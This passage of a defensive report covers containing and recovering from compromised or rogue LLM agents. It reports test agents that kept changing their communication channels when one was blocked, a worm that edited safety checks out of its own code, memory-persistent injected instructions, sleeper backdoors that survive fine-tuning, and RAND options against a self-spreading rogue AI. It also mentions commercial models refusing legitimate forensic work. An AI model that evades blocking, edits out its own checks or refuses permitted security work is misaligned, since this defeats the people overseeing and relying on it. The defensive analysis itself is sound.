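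*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how OpenAI's test agents passed commands and data through paste sites, file drops, an open proxy and datasets they had created, and switched to another whenever one stopped working. Blocking a single destination would not have cut the agents off. Hugging Face eventually shut them out of its systems completely, but they kept running at OpenAI.

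Cutting the connection can also set off an attack. For example, blocking the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm's traffic could have triggered its rule to destroy the user's files. Matsuoka notes that the public analysis doesn't show that every infection ran the rule. But an attacker could give an agent the same rule in one sentence of English. Defenders should therefore protect files and backups before or when they cut the connection.

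### What a defender gives up by cutting

Cutting a steered agent's link to its operator stops new orders and prevents stolen data from leaving. It also alerts the operator, because an agent that had been checking in every half hour suddenly stops. The operator may then switch to another way in or destroy evidence. The defender also loses the traffic that could have shown which other machines were involved and what the operator wanted.

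The risk is greatest when the defender has found only some of the attacker's footholds. CyberScoop describes a break-in at a US federal agency in which attackers put two implants on network devices. The first, Line Viper, gave them access to settings, credentials and encryption keys. They added the second, Firestarter, before the agency installed Cisco's September 2025 security patches. Firestarter survived the patching, and the attackers used it the following March to reinstall Line Viper.

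Watching for a while before acting therefore makes sense, but AI agents leave less time for it. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which a person set the objectives and AI agents carried out the break-in. The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. Four hours of watching would take up about 1 per cent of a two-week attack, but at least 40 per cent of this one.

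A defender can sometimes cut the connection only partially, letting the agent's check-ins through while blocking large uploads and refusing its riskier tool calls. The operator may mistake the failures for the ordinary unreliability of a hijacked assistant, at least for a few hours. This is a reasonable choice when the agent can access little of value, but a poor one when it has an administrator's password.

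Interrupting a self-contained agent with no attacker behind it can't alert an operator, so there is less reason to wait. Its traffic may still be worth recording, but its own logs are usually better evidence of its aim.

### Stopping an agent that needs no orders

The defender can stop such an agent at any of four points, each of which has a weakness:

- *Its process.* Ending the program stops the agent at once, but a scheduled task or another copy may start it again.
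- *Its credentials.* Without them the agent can't log in to mail, cloud accounts or other machines. It can still damage whatever it reaches without logging in, such as files on its own computer.
- *Its tools.* A gateway can refuse to send the agent's emails or run its commands. The gateway has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, since the laboratory worm edited safety checks out of its own code.
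- *Its inference.* An agent without a model can't plan. A provider can refuse service to a rented model, but someone has to find and shut down a model that runs on captured hardware.

The defender must also do this for every copy. In the laboratory worm's accidental outbreak, the researchers missed one copy, and it infected the network again. Suppose a worm has 20 copies, about the average in that experiment's main runs, and a defender has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the defender finds all of them with probability

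$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36.$$

Even at 99 per cent per copy, the chance of stopping every copy is only about 82 per cent. Stopping them all is much easier if they depend on something the defender controls. A company whose agents all use one tool gateway can stop every copy with one rule, including copies it hasn't found. A worm that runs on computing power it has captured may have no such shared dependency.

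### Containment and recovery

A compromised agent may have changed its memory, its settings and other machines before anyone noticed, so stopping it is only part of the response. The usual steps are:

1. *Isolate the agent.* Block its outgoing traffic, stop it from forwarding messages or synchronising memory with other agents, and make shared storage read-only. *SoK* also recommends freezing queues, so that jobs the agent has already lined up don't run later.
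2. *Revoke its credentials and end its sessions.* A new password may not end a login that is already open, so the defender needs to do both. Replacement credentials should wait until the end.
3. *Halt the agent.* Pausing it first allows the defender to copy its working memory, which disappears when the program closes.
4. *Preserve evidence.* This includes logs, conversations, retrieved documents and saved memory, along with a record of exactly which model, settings and add-ons the agent was using.
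5. *Clean its memory and configuration.*
6. *Replace the model if it is suspect.*
7. *Restore damaged data* from backups the agent could not reach.

Isolation and revocation come first because, as Matsuoka explains, they work even if nobody yet knows where the implant is or what triggers it.

Unit 42 recommends using automated procedures to revoke credentials, end sessions, freeze the systems that build and release software, and isolate cloud accounts, all at the same time. In the ransomware case, the agents had set up overlapping ways back in through login keys, cloud functions, cloud identities, software-release systems and rules that restart programs. If a team had closed these one at a time, the agents could have reopened the first while the team worked on the second. The attacker was also using the victim's AI services, so the victim had to treat access to its models as part of the break-in.

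Acting everywhere at once will interrupt legitimate work, and an automated procedure can do this on a false alarm. These interruptions are easier to accept if the procedure is reversible. For example, freezing a release system for an hour is a nuisance, but deleting accounts could cause lasting damage.

Defenders may need a model they control to examine the evidence. Commercial models refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work in July 2026, and Cisco Talos calls this growing problem the AI "safety penalty". A security team can test beforehand whether its model will analyze attack logs, and keep an open model ready if it won't.

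### Rebuilding what the agent stored

A harmful instruction can survive the replacement of the model, so Matsuoka gives each kind of stored material its own treatment:

| Stored material | How to make it safe |
|---|---|
| Memory, summaries and document indexes | Rebuild from records whose origin is known |
| Startup instructions and identity files | Restore signed copies kept where the agent can't write |
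| Add-ons and automatic start-up commands | Reinstall from an approved list, and change every credential they could reach |
| Templates and settings that came with the model | Reinstall them together with the software that loads the model |
| Model weights and adapters (small files that modify a model) | Replace them with a trusted version, and withdraw copies made from the suspect one |
| Emails and documents in the current session | Clear the session, and quarantine the material before anyone reopens it |

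Memory is probably the hardest of these. Restoring the whole database from yesterday's backup is quick but may bring the implant back. Rebuilding it entry by entry is possible only if the system records where each entry came from, and many systems don't.

The owner can't count on malicious instructions disappearing from an agent's memory over time. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested an attack on agents that save what they observe and reuse it in later sessions. Cutting off old text, summarising it and ranking memories by relevance did not reliably remove the instructions, and the agents could still seem useful on normal tasks.

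Fine-tuning a suspect model on clean examples is also unreliable, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed. Matsuoka mentions a more specialised training method that removed backdoors better in the models tested, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. Replacing the suspect model with a trusted version, if one exists, is simpler.

Some of this work could happen inside the agent. *AIR* (2026) builds checks, containment, recovery and measures against recurrence into an agent's action loop. This could suit an agent that makes an honest mistake, such as deleting the wrong emails, because the response can be immediate. It is less suitable if an attacker has altered the agent's memory or harness, since the attacker may be able to alter the response too. Matsuoka's controls are outside the agent for this reason.

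Backups need similar protection, because an agent that can delete files may also be able to delete their backups or shorten how long the company keeps them. Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administrators. After the rebuild, the owner should stop other agents from synchronising the old material back, test the system with harmless decoys, and restore network and messaging access gradually.

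### Closing every route

A defender would prefer to set up controls beforehand so that no attack can get far. Matsuoka works out which combinations of controls would be enough against the "Order 66" scenario, in which many agents carry a dormant destructive rule. He lists everything the attack needs, then looks for *minimal cut sets*, which are groups of controls that block every route but would leave at least one open if any control were dropped.

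Every version of the attack needs six things. Someone must plant the rule, the rule must survive until needed, and something must trigger it. The agent must then have the authority to act, an important target must be within its reach, and the defenders must fail to contain the damage and recover. Call these six together $C$. The attack must also reach many agents, which can happen in three ways:

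- A popular model or add-on carries the rule to many agents ($R_I$), and a trigger reaches them later ($R_T$).
- The attacker plants the rule after release, for example through shared memory ($R_S$), and a trigger reaches the agents later ($R_T$).
- Infected agents pass the attack to one another ($R_P$).

In symbols, where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or", the attack succeeds only if

$$C \land \big[(R_I \land R_T)\lor(R_S \land R_T)\lor R_P\big].$$

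Blocking any one of the six elements of $C$ stops every version, so each is a cut set by itself. If the defender can't rely on blocking any of them, the other two minimal cut sets are $\{R_T, R_P\}$ and $\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$.

To block $\{R_T, R_P\}$, a company with 500 agents that read outside email and message one another could quarantine mass emails before any agent reads them, which blocks $R_T$, and stop agents from passing instructions to one another, which blocks $R_P$. An infected add-on could still be on all 500 machines, but the attacker's signal wouldn't reach most of them, and the few it reached couldn't pass it on. The company needs both controls, because one triggered agent could alert the rest if only mass emails were blocked, and the attacker could email all 500 directly if only instructions between agents were blocked.

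This set has a gap if the trigger is a date, because every agent has a clock and the company can't stop the date from reaching it. The company would have to use the other set (checking every release, controlling what enters shared memory and blocking spread between agents) or block one of the six common requirements.

None of the sets includes blocking the attacker's control server, because a planted rule needs no live channel. The sets also concern damage to many agents at once, so the company in the example could still lose the files of the few agents that received the signal.

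Matsuoka considers three of the six cases easier to block reliably than the others. Controls outside the model can use fixed rules to limit an agent's authority, protect important targets and keep backups safe for recovery. Detecting a hidden rule or trigger requires judging what text or weights mean, which is much less certain. In experiments Matsuoka cites, attackers who adapted to their target defeated most of twelve defences against malicious prompts more than 90 per cent of the time. Strict control of authority also limits which tasks an agent can complete. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from directing an agent's actions, completed 67 per cent of the tasks in a standard test while maintaining its security guarantee.

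The same control would help against agents with no planted rule, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. It works only if every route to a tool passes through it, and OpenAI's agents searched very persistently for routes that bypassed it.

### Agents that nobody controls

An agent that has spread across many owners' machines, or runs on computers its operator has stolen, may have no owner who can carry out these steps. Other organisations would have to disrupt it from outside.

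Cloud companies could deny a compromised agent computing power. They might begin by suspending an account or slowing its processors, and cut the power on site only with strong evidence of a major threat. An agent skilled at hacking can't easily disable a physical switch. Cloud companies often check little more than a customer's payment details, so stricter identity checks would make it harder for an agent to rent computers or move money. These checks would be less effective against an agent that steals computing power.

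Internet providers could block traffic between the agent's copies. That would hinder copies that need to coordinate, but not a copy that runs its own model and has its target on the same machine. Providers would also have difficulty singling out traffic sent through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom.

Defenders might also attack the agent's model by planting text that makes it malfunction. They would have to put the text where the agent will read it, and would usually have little chance to test what works. If they can identify the model and it is openly available, they can practise on their own copy, but otherwise the attack is unlikely to work.

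Governments can sometimes clean up infected machines directly. The US Justice Department has used a search and seizure warrant to remove malware from hundreds of computers in the United States. Cleaning up machines abroad would require other governments' help.

Vermeer (2025) considers a far more extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens humanity or the US government. The paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, was written for RAND, an American research organisation, and examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

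One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A strong pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless metal-clad building would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

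Another is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer thinks the United States might attempt in three ways:

| Method | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest network companies withdraw the routes they announce to other networks | Nearly the whole internet would become unreachable | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes |
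| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system (DNS) | Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States | Stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead |
| Disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchanges, as well as satellites and private links |

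All three would severely disrupt finance, public safety and much else. They would also only contain the AI, because copies with their own models could keep running on the machines they already occupied. People would have to find and remove those copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The third measure is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that would remove it from infected machines. The hunters could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the controls on the hunters might make them too weak to defeat it, and if they escaped those controls, they would become a second threat. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly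 speculative.

Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and it deliberately omits local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Vermeer expects such measures to do less collateral damage than a pulse where defenders can identify specific targets. Many of the doubts also depend on the opponent being very capable. The agents in the 2026 testing incidents were far less capable, and OpenAI could stop its own agents by ending the runs.

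Vermeer mainly recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on responses with other countries beforehand. Governments would also need to know whose agents they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution proved to be a key need in shaping the international response. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, even though neither company was trying to hide anything from the other.
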